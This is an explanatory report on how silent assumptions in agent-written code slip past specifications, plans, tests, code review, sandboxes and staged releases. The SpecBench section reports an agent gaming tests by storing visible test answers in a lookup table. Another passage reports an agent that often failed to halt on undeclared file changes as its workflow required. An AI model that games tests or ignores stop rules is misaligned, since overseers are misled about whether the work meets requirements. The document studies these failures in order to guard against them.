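Agarwal and colleagues show with an example why recording a value alone isn't enough. A specification sets a session to expire after 30 minutes, and the code uses 60. The agent may have ignored the specification, or someone may have changed the limit to 60 later and forgotten to update the specification. An automatic check would find the mismatch, but deciding which number to correct takes more information, such as a note with the date and reason for the change.

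Existing files rarely contain such reasons. Most archived change records were drafted by agents and describe what changed but not why. No one in the interviews described a tool that records rejected designs. A check against the specification may also miss a silent assumption. If the file specifies "delivery time in days" but not the date format, an agent can truthfully report that code with either format matches it.

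Most tool users read only part of the specifications or had other agents review them. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that a person write or approve the acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished software must meet.

Most practitioners in the study found that agents worked more reliably with specifications, although they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit reported using two to three times as many tokens and taking about twice as long, and after months couldn't prove that the code was better. Part of the benefit may come from writing the specification, because a developer who has to describe the goal notices what is still undecided.

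*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes decision records that include reasons. Each record contains one decision, the alternatives that the user rejected, the consequences, and an event that should prompt a review. For a decision about the date format, that event might be a switch to a new order system. The user has to approve the record before the agent continues.

Writing a rule into a workflow doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The coordinating agent in this workflow was supposed to stop whenever a file changed that no task had declared. It flagged such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of them. Most of the changes came from requests the authors made during the work or from the software environment, so they weren't necessarily harmful. The authors ran all nine pieces of work themselves, without a comparison group.

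Outdated records are also risky, because agents tend to follow them. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment of 320 runs with Claude Code and Codex in which an instruction file no longer matched the code. Without a corrective instruction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file.

### Plans before code

Many coding agents also have a plan mode, which produces a shorter record for a single task. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design in which a planning agent can read files but not change them. The agent explores the project and presents a plan, which the user approves or sends back with comments.

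Developers value plans partly because plans reveal hidden choices. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that some developers write the plan with the agent to expose assumptions and missing details before any code exists. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said changing a design early is better than changing code later, but they found it hard to state their goals precisely in ordinary language.

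Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested the idea in a controlled study of spreadsheet tasks. Each of the 24 participants did one task with a plan mode and a similar task without it, using the same model. The plan mode first asked the user questions. If the user skipped one, the agent made an assumption and showed it in the plan.

| Measure | With plan mode | Without |
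|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Messages spent refining the finished spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Requirements that came up only after the agent had edited the spreadsheet | 14% | 41% |

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and preferred the plan mode on most measures, but the finished spreadsheets had much the same features with or without it. The tasks were open-ended, such as making a personal budget, so the study can't show whether plans keep an agent from misreading a request that has a right answer.

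Only 10 of the 24 participants changed anything in the first plan. The questions may have already settled what mattered to the other 14, or those participants may have read the plan as casually as people read specifications, but the study doesn't show which.

A plan can also be too brief to reveal the choice that matters. Kumar and colleagues limited their plans to seven steps of one sentence each and told the agent to leave out technical details. That keeps a plan readable, but "Calculate the delivery time for each order" would fit the format without specifying whether the day or the month comes first in a date. A plan is also written before the code, so unlike a list drawn from the finished program, it can't include choices that the model makes only while writing the code.

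*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that few public projects keep agents' plans once the work is done, though developers may store more on their own machines. It proposes comparing how often teams later undo changes made with and without a plan file, which would test more directly whether the files help.

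## What tests and code review catch and miss

Plans and decision records help only if someone compares them with the finished code, and in practice tests and code review do much of that work. But passing every test may provide no evidence about a silent assumption.

Suppose a company asks an agent to bill customers who cancel partway through a month for the days they used. The agent writes this function:

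```python
def final_bill(monthly_cents, first_day, cancel_day):
    days = (cancel_day - first_day).days
    return round(monthly_cents * days / 30)
```

The request didn't specify whether customers pay for the day they cancel, and the code makes that day free. It treats every month as 30 days long. Python's `round` takes an exact half to the nearest even number, so a bill of 1,502.5 cents becomes 1,502. The function also relies on the company's price list being in cents. The agent then adds a test for a customer who pays 30 euros a month:

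```python
assert final_bill(3000, date(2026, 6, 1), date(2026, 6, 16)) == 1500
```

The test passes, but it can't detect the assumption that every month has 30 days. June has 30 days, so a program that counted the real days in each month would also return 1,500. The dates do distinguish between ways of treating the day of cancellation, because a company that charges for that day would expect 1,600. But if the agent took the 1,500 from its own code, the test only repeats the assumption already in the code.

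### Tests on which the readings agree

Mitsui measured how often generated tests miss an open decision. Three models each wrote five test suites from the description of each of the 40 small tasks in the decision-pin study, for 600 suites in all. Mitsui ran each suite on the task's two reference programs and called the suite silent if no test passed on one program and failed on the other.

Of the 600 suites, 42.7% were silent, with rates ranging from 31.0% to 49.5% depending on the model. These are short functions with decision points that a model had drafted, so the rate could be quite different in a large project.

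The other 57.3% of the suites aren't necessarily right. A suite that separates the two programs favours one of them, and the model chose which one without asking. If the code follows the other reading, a test fails and shows the developer that there is a choice to make, but if the code and the tests share a reading, every test passes and the tests don't reveal the choice.

Coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, is little help here, though developers often judge a test suite by it. `final_bill` has no branches, so the June test alone covers every line.

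Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) studied coverage on a larger scale in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, using 6,066 faulty programs that five models had written for programming exercises, some of them from deliberately vague descriptions. They repeatedly picked small sets of generated tests that matched the coverage of the full set. Tests picked for line coverage included an input that made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one in 32.9% of cases. For tests picked for branch coverage, the figure was 38.9%.

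A test caught the fault in only about 1 to 2% of cases. In most of the remaining cases where an input exposed the fault, the test's expected result was wrong, so nothing alerted the developer. These rates are too pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because Hamidi and colleagues kept only hard faults, which fewer than a quarter of the available tests could expose. Even so, tests reached the fault far more often than they caught it.

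### Tests that copy the code

Before language models, automatic test generators already treated a program's existing behaviour as correct. EvoSuite, an established tool for Java, runs the program and records the output as the expected result. Such tests can warn a developer when later changes alter the program's behaviour, but they can't find a mistake that is already there. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tested four language models, all now old, on code from 24 Java projects and found that the models also mainly captured what the code did, not what it was meant to do. The models did better when the tests had meaningful names.

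*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how buggy code misleads models that write tests, using 11 newer models and 318 Java methods that had contained real bugs. One method compares two pieces of text. It should return true for two copies of "abc" even if the program stores them differently, but the buggy version returned false. A model that saw the buggy code wrote a test requiring the method to return false.

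Zhao and colleagues ran every model-written test on both the buggy and the corrected version of the code. A test catches the bug if it fails only on the buggy version, and it protects the bug if it fails only on the corrected one. When the models were given the buggy code, 2.98% of their tests caught the bug and 3.84% protected it. When they were given the corrected code, those shares were 8.51% and 0.46%.

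Nobody has the corrected code when they need the test, so the researchers looked for a substitute. They had the model write a description of what the method should do, then write tests from that description:

| What the model saw when writing tests | Tests that catch the bug | Tests that protect the bug | Buggy methods caught, out of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 2.98% | 3.84% | 45 |
| Buggy code and the description | 3.17% | 3.80% | 52 |
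| Description only | 4.50% | 2.69% | 73 |
| Neither | 2.52% | 1.62% | 55 |

Adding the description made little difference when the models could still see the code. Removing the code helped much more, and even models that saw neither the code nor the description caught bugs in more methods than models that saw the buggy code.

This remedy probably works less well for silent assumptions than for bugs. The model still writes its description from the buggy code, and it has to infer the intended behaviour from clues such as the method's name. The name `equals` is a strong clue, but `final_bill` doesn't indicate whether to charge for the day of cancellation, so a description based on the code would probably say that the day is free.

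A better model may not solve the problem either. Models that wrote a higher share of bug-catching tests when given corrected code also tended to write a higher share of bug-protecting tests when given buggy code (a correlation of 0.72). They seem to be better at working out what the code does, whether or not it's right.

Many developers ask for code first and then, in the same conversation, for tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) reproduced this with five models and programs known to be faulty. Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation that contained only the task description. Showing the model both the description and the code was only about two percentage points better than showing it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or verify its tests didn't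 remove the disadvantage.

The advantage of leaving out the code also held for deliberately weakened task descriptions. Tests based on those descriptions alone caught 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests based on both the description and the code. This is encouraging, because a vague request could have left the model with too little to work from. But a "fault" here means a departure from the exercise's original solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a new conversation settles an open question correctly. For `final_bill`, it might just produce another guess.

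*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports a similar result on a much smaller scale. For each of ten bugs, five models wrote expected results from a business requirement without seeing the code, and these results agreed more with the requirement than with the program. However, the researchers had written each requirement from the known correction, so it already contained the relevant rule, which real requests often omit.

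### When the test outlives the mistake

A test that asserts faulty behavior does most of its damage when someone tries to correct the code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, 2026) followed such tests through the history of three open-source projects, including pandas. They inserted small faults into 145 past pull requests, keeping only faults that the project's own tests missed. A model then wrote tests for the changed code and had up to six attempts to make each test pass.

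Depending on the project, 8 to 17% of the tests passed with the fault in place and failed without it. Only 2.4 to 4.8% caught the fault. Several commits later, 83 to 91% of the tests that passed only with the fault still behaved the same way. A developer who corrected the fault would see such a test fail and have to work out whether the correction or the test was wrong.

The tests protect more faults than they catch partly because the model revises each test until it passes on the faulty code. Charoosaei and colleagues chose this design because existing tools work that way. A team can do better by having a person look at a failing test before the agent changes its expected result, since that failure may be the only sign of the mistake.

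### Visible and hidden tests

An agent that can see the tests may also fit its code to them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads JSON files to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would.

In one task, an agent had to build a database. Its program passed all the visible tests, including those for joining two tables and for grouping rows, but only 35% of the hidden ones. When a query both joined tables and grouped rows, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added.

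A more extreme case came from a task to build a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the computer. The agent stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the lookup table because of its higher visible score.

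SpecBench calls the difference between the two scores the "reward hacking gap", though deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the agent had missed edge cases or built features that didn't work together, which looks more like poor engineering than cheating.

The gap tends to grow with the size of the program. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. The body reports 27 points at the 90th percentile, so that figure describes unusually bad runs. Size is also a weak predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21), so some small tasks had larger gaps than some large ones.

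Adding more demanding visible tests, which combined features, reduced the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

SpecBench shows that an agent can pass all the visible tests while breaking written requirements. Those passes are even weaker evidence that the code follows a rule nobody wrote down. SpecBench doesn't measure silent assumptions, because the specification already requires everything in the hidden tests, but a team can use the same method by keeping a few distinguishing inputs hidden from the agent.

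### Tests that can expose an assumption

Suppose all four assumptions in `final_bill` are wrong. The company charges for the day of cancellation, counts the real days in each month, rounds half cents up and keeps its price list in euros. Different kinds of test would reveal different mistakes:

| Kind of test | Cancellation day is free | Months have 30 days | Half cents go to the even cent | Prices are in cents |
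|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A property: a full month costs the full price | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with a second program | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reconciliation with June's accounts | Yes | No | Only if totals must match to the cent | Yes |
| Range and unit checks on the price list | No | No | No | Yes |

**Distinguishing inputs.** These are the most direct check on a known decision. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they are in the code:

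| Decision | Input | Result of `final_bill` | Result of the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the day of cancellation free? | 3,000 cents a month, 1 to 16 June | 1,500 | 1,600 |
| How long is a month? | 3,000 cents a month, 1 to 16 July | 1,500 | 1,452 |
| Where does half a cent go? | 3,005 cents a month, 1 to 16 June | 1,502 | 1,503 |

Someone who knows the company's rules must choose the expected result, and a distinguishing input doesn't help with a decision that nobody has thought of. TiCoder, an earlier system that Mitsui describes, looks for such inputs automatically. It ranks tests by how evenly they split a set of sampled programs, and the user then accepts or rejects the top test. Like ClarifyGPT, it depends on the samples behaving differently.

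These tests also miss the error in the price list, because they supply their own prices.

**Properties.** A property is a statement that should hold for every valid input. One for billing is that a customer who stays for a whole month pays the monthly price:

```python
for month in range(1, 12):
    bill = final_bill(3000, date(2026, month, 1), date(2026, month + 1, 1))
    assert bill == 3000
```

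This test stops at January, when the function returns 3,100. In February it would have returned 2,800. The tester didn't need to suspect the 30-day month, which is the main advantage of a property over a single example. Property-based testing tools can also generate thousands of inputs.

The property doesn't detect the rounding rule, since a full month leaves no fraction to round. It also doesn't detect that the day of cancellation is free, because the test makes the same assumption when it treats someone who cancels on 1 February as having used only January. Some companies do bill by a 30-day month, so a failure shows that the code and the property are inconsistent, and a person still has to decide which is right.

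Another programmer or model can write the function from the original request without seeing the first version. Running both versions on last year's cancellations shows where they differ. If the first assumes every month has 30 days and the second counts the real days, their bills will match in June and differ in July. Nobody has to work out the right answer in advance, and the same comparison can later run on live data.

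The programs agree wherever they make the same assumption. In this example, both subtract the two dates and use Python's `round`, so comparing their outputs reveals neither the free day nor the rounding rule. Asking the same model for the second program is a particularly weak check, because Richter and Papadakis found that repeated programs from one model often interpret the task the same way. A person who knows the billing rules would be a better choice to write it.

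**Reconciliation.** The company can also compare the program's total with a figure it already trusts. Suppose ten customers on the 30-euro plan cancelled in June, and the accounts show that they paid for the day of cancellation. Once the price list is in the right unit, the program's total is 10 euros too low. That is one euro per customer, the price of one day, which suggests that the program leaves out the day of cancellation.

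Checking against June's accounts can't reveal the assumption that every month has 30 days, because June does, and checking a longer period may not help much. If customers cancel at a steady rate, February's bills are about 7% too low and those for 31-day months are about 3% too high. These errors partly offset each other, so the total for the year is only 1.4% too high and would pass a check that allows a 2% difference. Reconciliation also fails if the trusted figure came from a system with the same mistake.

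**Range, unit and schema checks.** A schema lists the columns a file must have and the type of data in each. Checks on the price list could require a currency column containing only "EUR" and monthly prices between 500 and 50,000 cents. If the file lists a 30-euro plan as 30.00, the range check stops the program. Without that check, the program would read the price as 30 cents and bill a customer 15 cents for half a month.

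Unlike the other tests, these checks can run every time new data arrives, so they still help if someone changes the file's format next year. They miss errors if their limits are too loose. Moonwell's programs checked only that a price was above zero, which let through a price of $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200. A sensible lower limit would have stopped it. The checks also can't detect a wrong value that looks normal. For example, no range would show whether a 30-euro price includes tax, because the number is plausible either way.

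### Asking a model to review the code

The problems a model finds in code review depend heavily on what it's asked to review. Mitsui had a model review ten of the benchmark tasks three times each. Mitsui gave the model the specification, the tests and the finished code, and asked it to look for places where the code might depart from what the user intended. Only 4 of the 30 reviews named the open decision.

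When Mitsui asked for a review of the requirement instead, all 30 reviews named the chosen decision. But the reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that decision. Some of the other points may have been useful too, but seven is a lot to read for every short function.

Ten tasks are too few for a precise rate, but the difference between 4 and 30 is too large to attribute to chance. It probably arises partly because finished code already includes an answer to each question, and a reasonable answer doesn't stand out. It therefore makes sense to list the questions the request leaves open first, then check how the code handles each one. For `final_bill`, a reviewer who starts with "Do customers pay for the day they cancel?" only has to check one subtraction.

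Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a 2026 post on the Katana Quant blog, found a similar contrast with a different kind of problem. In over 3,000 trials, five leading models wrote code for ten common situations in which programs fail once they are in use, then reviewed their own work. The models caught the critical failure in 13% of open-ended reviews, but explained it every time when asked directly about the situation that causes it.

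One task was to write a scheduler that runs jobs such as sending daily emails or processing payments. The models added a lock, which keeps two threads within one program from interfering with each other. But large services often run several copies of a program, and the lock has no effect between copies. Each copy would run every job, so customers could receive two emails or be charged twice. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in their own reviews, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. All five predicted the double charge when asked what would happen with two copies running.

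In another task, the code loaded a whole database table into memory before writing it to a file. A review praised the code for handling one row at a time, which it didn't do. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the model calculated that the data would take up about 500 GB and that the program would crash.

This informal experiment tested known failure patterns, not ambiguous requests, although the scheduler does contain a silent assumption that only one copy will run. The direct questions also gave away much of the answer, since someone who thinks to ask about two copies has already found the weak point. A stricter test would ask the models the same question about a scheduler that handles several copies correctly, to see whether they still report a failure. Even so, the results suggest that the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it until a specific question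 prompted them to.

### Asking a person

People also miss these choices. Moonwell's reviewers approved the wrong price, and the experts in Miao and colleagues' study passed most of the data analyses they were shown. Both groups saw finished work that looked reasonable.

One response is to require a more experienced reviewer. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on the Financial Times, reported that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, and that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for such changes.

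Amazon disputes this account. It told Fortune (2026) that it doesn't require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. It also said that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton adds that Amazon attributed the AI-related incident to an engineer who had acted on inaccurate information. The episode is therefore poor evidence that generated code caused the outages, and it can't show whether senior approval would prevent them.

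For catching silent assumptions, a reviewer's knowledge of the particular system probably matters more than seniority. The person who wrote the company's billing rules would notice the 30-day month in `final_bill` at once, but a senior engineer from another department might miss it because the three lines are tidy and pass their test. It might be better to send each change to someone who knows where its numbers should come from.

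### Three questions for every constant

A reviewer who doesn't know the rules can still find out which choices need checking. For every constant, default and fallback in a change, the reviewer can ask where it came from, what else it could be, and what would show it to be wrong. For the billing function, the answers might be:

| Choice in the code | Where did it come from? | What else could it be? | What would show it to be wrong? |
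|---|---|---|---|
| `/ 30` | The agent chose it | The real number of days in the month | A full February that costs 2,800 cents instead of 3,000 |
| `(cancel_day - first_day).days` | Python's way of subtracting dates | One day more | June accounts that are higher by one day's price per customer |
| `round` | Python's default | A rule that always rounds half a cent up | An invoice for 1,503 cents where the program gives 1,502 |
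| `monthly_cents` | The agent's guess about the price list | Euros | A price below 500 in the file |

The first question separates documented choices from guesses. "The agent chose it" is an acceptable answer for the width of a chart but not for the length of a billing month. If the second question reveals a serious alternative, someone who knows the company's rules has to choose between them. The answer to the third can then become a permanent test, with the expected result supplied by that person instead of the code.

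Checking every constant in a large change would take too long, so a reviewer should start with those that affect money, deletions or data that other programs use.

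## Sandboxes, trial runs and staged release

If reviewers and tests both miss a wrong choice, a team can still limit what the program does on its first runs and look closely at the results. Take the shop whose configuration file marked the unit of weight as a guess. It charges customers €2 per kilogram for shipping and asks an agent to replace the old program that calculates the charges. The warehouse's file has a column headed `weight` with no unit. The scales record pounds, which the old program converted to kilograms. The agent never saw that program and assumed kilograms:

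```python
charge = row["weight"] * 2.00
```

A 10-pound parcel weighs 4.54 kilograms and should cost €9.07, but the new program charges €20.00. Every charge is about 2.2 times the correct amount, but none looks absurd.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code that nobody fully trusts yet. For the shipping program, a developer might set one up like this:

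1. Copy last month's warehouse file and customer list into a separate folder. The program works on the copy, which the developer can delete afterwards.
2. Let the program write only to that folder, so it can't change the shop's other files.
3. Block the network, or allow only a short list of addresses, so the program can't email customers.
4. Leave out the passwords and keys for the live database and the payment service. Without them, the program can't charge anyone even if it gets onto the network.
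5. Set limits on time, memory and disk space, which stop a program that gets stuck in a loop.

Coding tools provide parts of this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a sandbox for the shell commands that the agent runs. By default, these commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary one, and the tool controls which internet addresses they can reach. But the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and its default settings let commands read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords. The agent's own file-editing tools run outside it. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox alone insufficient for unattended work and suggests adding a container or virtual machine, which can isolate the whole agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar sandbox for Codex, with network access off by default.

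Both tools normally let the agent change files in the project folder. If that folder holds the shop's only copy of its customer list, a sandboxed program can still overwrite it, so the first step matters even when the tool supplies the others.

### What a sandbox lets through

The shipping program runs in this sandbox without an error and writes a file of charges. No customer has paid too much yet, but none of the sandbox's restrictions check whether a 10 means pounds or kilograms. A program that reads dollars as euros, or the month as the day, would also run without an error.

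Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, measured how often sandboxed programs run and still give wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python programs to answer 30 questions with data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The programs had 45 seconds to run and could contact only Eurostat. Necula repeated every question three times under each of four conditions:

| What the model received | Programs that ran | Wrong answers among those that ran |
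|---|---|---|
| The question and the name of the dataset | 71 of 90 | 64.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 69 of 90 | 33.3% |
| Also up to two more attempts after a failure, with error messages | 90 of 90 | 23.3% |
| The same extra attempts, without error messages | 87 of 90 | 20.7% |

The last two conditions each produced 69 correct answers out of 90. The error messages added nothing beyond the chance to try again, probably because a program that runs with the wrong unit doesn't produce an error message. In the second condition, the sandbox's safety check also rejected 15 programs merely for importing `sys`, a standard Python module, while 23 programs with wrong answers ran.

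This was a small experiment with one model, and many of the wrong answers came from ordinary mistakes. Wrong units account for only two to seven of the 90 runs in each condition, and some of those may be correct numbers with the wrong label. In an earlier version of the experiment, the instructions didn't specify how programs should write units or label rankings, so the scoring marked some correct figures as wrong. Necula found that this had lowered the score for the third condition by 23.4 percentage points.

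### Making a trial run informative

A trial run can reveal more if its data resembles the data the program will process in use. Google's chapter *Data Processing Pipelines* recommends a dry run on 1% of the real data, followed by tests on a full copy or a representative part. A dry run does the calculations but skips the final writes. Copies of real data need the same protection as the originals because they contain the same personal details.

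A 1% sample is enough to reveal a wrong unit, which affects every parcel, but it can easily miss a rare case. If two parcels in 10,000 have no recorded weight, a random sample of 100 has only about a 2% chance of including either. The developer should therefore deliberately add unusual rows to the sample. *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (Coucke, Sodt and colleagues, 2021) describes practice at Google and Slack and mentions a test dataset made up of every exception that earlier bugs had revealed.

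Rows with a known answer are even more useful. Suppose the warehouse weighs a five-kilogram sack of flour and the scales record 11.02, its weight in pounds. The program treats that number as kilograms and charges €22.04 for shipping instead of €10.00. A tester can catch the mistake with this one sack because its weight is known independently of the program.

Test data made up by the same model may not expose a wrong assumption. A model that assumed the weights were in kilograms when it wrote the program could easily invent a test file of parcels weighing 2, 5 and 10 kilograms. The charges would be right for those parcels, and the trial would succeed. This is an inference from how often models repeat the same interpretation, not an experimental result. Synthetic data is still useful for checking how the program handles blanks, duplicates or very large files.

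The developer also needs to see what the program would do to the live system. Google describes a pattern called two-phase mutation. The program first stores its intended changes in a temporary place, a separate step checks them, and only then does another step apply them. For the shop, the intended charges might look like this beside the old program's:

| Weight in the file | Intended charge | Old program's charge |
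|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | €4.40 | €2.00 |
| 10.00 | €20.00 | €9.07 |
| 11.02 | €22.04 | €10.00 |

Someone who saw only the intended charges might approve them. The table shows that they are all about 2.2 times the old ones, which suggests a mix-up between pounds and kilograms, since a kilogram is about 2.2 pounds.

The length of a list of intended changes can also reveal a wrong constant. Coucke and colleagues give the example of a program that deletes data from accounts after 60 days without activity. If the rule that selects accounts contained a wrong value, the program could delete every user's data. The list would then show all users under "accounts to delete", which would be hard to miss.

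Comparisons work less well when a release is supposed to change the results. If the shop also raises its shipping price by 10%, a reviewer expects higher charges and may not notice that they are 2.4 times as high. The shop should release the rewritten program at the old price, so that any difference needs an explanation, and raise the price later.

### Running the new program beside the old

A trial on last month's file can't include what arrives next month, so the shop can run the old and new programs on each day's parcels for a while, compare the results and charge customers only what the old one calculates. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls this "shadow deployment".

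A parallel run would expose the wrong unit on the first day, but only because the old program converts the weights correctly. If the old program also read pounds as kilograms, their charges would match and the run would miss the error. If the shop had never charged for shipping before, there would be no old charges to compare against, and someone would have to work out a few by hand.

The new program must also be unable to act on its results. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that artificial test traffic sent to a billing system could lead card companies to charge real customers. The shop can avoid this by withholding the payment key from the new program until the comparison is over.

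### Releasing to a few customers first

Next, the new program charges a small share of customers, and engineers compare those customers with the rest. This is called a canary release. Google suggests starting with one or two accounts, then moving to about 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the data.

Whether a canary release exposes the wrong unit depends on what the shop measures. In an example about a web service, Google recommends watching error codes and response times, which would look normal here. The shop would have to compare the average charge per parcel, and do so separately for each program. If both groups of customers send similar parcels, the figures would be:

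| Customers on the new program | Rise in the shop's total charges | Rise for customers on the new program |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 120% |
| 10% | 12% | 120% |
| 50% | 60% | 120% |
| 100% | 120% | 120% |

At the 1% stage, the increase in the total would be lost in the normal variation from day to day.

The choice of customers and the length of the trial matter too. If a British warehouse was the only one that recorded pounds, a first release to German customers would not reveal the problem. If invoices go out once a month, a two-day trial would end before any customer could complain.

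Unlike a parallel run, a canary release causes some of the damage it is meant to detect, because the chosen customers are actually overcharged. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests that splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises, but that a parallel run or human approval is more appropriate for one that changes records.

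Canary releases seem to prevent failures in general. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. The share could be lower for silent assumptions, because a canary detects crashes and slow responses much more easily than a plausible wrong number. No study seems to have measured how often canary releases or parallel runs catch such assumptions in agent-written code.

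### Limits that halt the program

A program can also check its own results before it applies them, and stop if they look implausible. Three limits the shop might set would have very different effects:

- **Each charge must be between €1 and €200.** The wrong charge of €20.00 passes.
- **The number of parcels must be close to last week's.** It is, because the mistake doesn't add or remove any parcels.
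- **Total charges may be at most 50% above last week's.** The program passes at the 1% and 10% stages and stops at the 50% stage. If the shop applied the limit only to customers on the new program, it would stop at 1%.

Tighter limits catch smaller errors but also halt the program more often when nothing is wrong. A 10% limit on the total would stop the program at the 10% stage, but it might also stop it during a busy week before Christmas. Coucke and colleagues mention that a World Cup match can push a count outside its normal range.

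In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checks on AI agents that analyse data. Their system, RADAR, compares each operation with what the agent has already seen in the data. For example, if a complete list of the values in a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States". It doesn't reject the filter if the agent has seen only a partial preview, because "United States" might appear further down. It also stops an agent from combining two five-row tables without a rule for matching them, which would produce 25 meaningless rows.

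On 1,054 tasks, RADAR's agents returned 289 wrong results without reporting a problem, compared with 405 for the best existing system. Part of that improvement came from a better way of finding relevant data. The checks seem to have helped most with errors in transforming data, which fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of the results delivered. Choosing the wrong data or scope remained the most common error, falling only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This fits the shipping example, since RADAR can reject an operation that contradicts the data, but nothing in the warehouse's file contradicts reading 10 as kilograms.

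### Writes that can be undone

If the wrong charges do get through, the shop needs a way to undo them. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents never write directly to the live tables. Each agent works on a branch, a separate version of the data that takes up little extra space. When a person approves the result, the system merges the branch into the live tables in a single step, and it can later return any table to an earlier version. Three of the six researchers work for Bauplan, which sells the system.

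If a run fails halfway, a branch keeps its partial results out of the live tables. The shipping program finishes without failing, so only the check before the merge can keep its results out. In *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025), the owner of the data writes that check as a program. A check that every parcel has a positive charge would miss the wrong unit, but one that included the sack of flour would catch it. The paper's demonstration repaired a pipeline that had crashed because of incompatible software packages, so it doesn't show how well such checks catch silent assumptions.

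Automatic rollback that responds to failures has the same limitation, because a wrong unit doesn't make the program fail. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that its prototype restored the original files after all 20 failures the researchers caused. Installing a package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, which is a 39% increase, although the paper gives it as 14.5%.

Even a manual rollback can be incomplete. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that common agent tools restore files but not the memory of running programs. A program that had already loaded "kg" as the unit could keep using it after the developer restored the right configuration file.

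Some effects are outside the system. The shop can restore its table of charges, but it has to refund customers' payments one by one, and it can't take back the invoices it emailed. It would do better to save the new program's charges as drafts and send the invoices a few days later, though the delay only helps if someone checks the drafts.

### Delays and approvals

All these steps take time, and a correction usually has to go through them too. Coucke and colleagues calculate that a weekly program that needs two successful runs before each promotion takes six weeks to get through four stages. That wait is reasonable for a new feature, but if the shop found the wrong unit only after the full release, customers would pay too much for another six weeks while the fix went through the same stages. Moonwell's fix had to wait five days for the same reason.

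Blocking all changes can also cause failures. Google once stopped all updates to a group of such programs because it considered them too risky. According to Coucke and colleagues, this led to another outage, because the software that the programs relied on kept changing.

A team can reduce this problem by making it much quicker to stop a program than to change it. The shop could let any employee pause the new program or switch back to the old one at once, and keep the slow process for new code. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* recommends deciding before a canary release what result will end it and who has the authority to stop it. Switching back quickly requires the shop to keep the old program working for a while.

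Approvals take attention as well as time. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve. Sheng and colleagues expect that checking agents' work will soon be the bottleneck, because agents can explore data faster than people can review the results. Coucke and colleagues describe a policy that requires more manual checks for changes that can affect all the data at once, and none for changes that go through a fully automatic gradual release. An automatic release still needs a measurement that would reveal the mistake, such as the average charge per parcel. For the shipping program, an employee who approves the first batch of charges could start by checking the charges for three parcels whose weight in kilograms the shop already knows.
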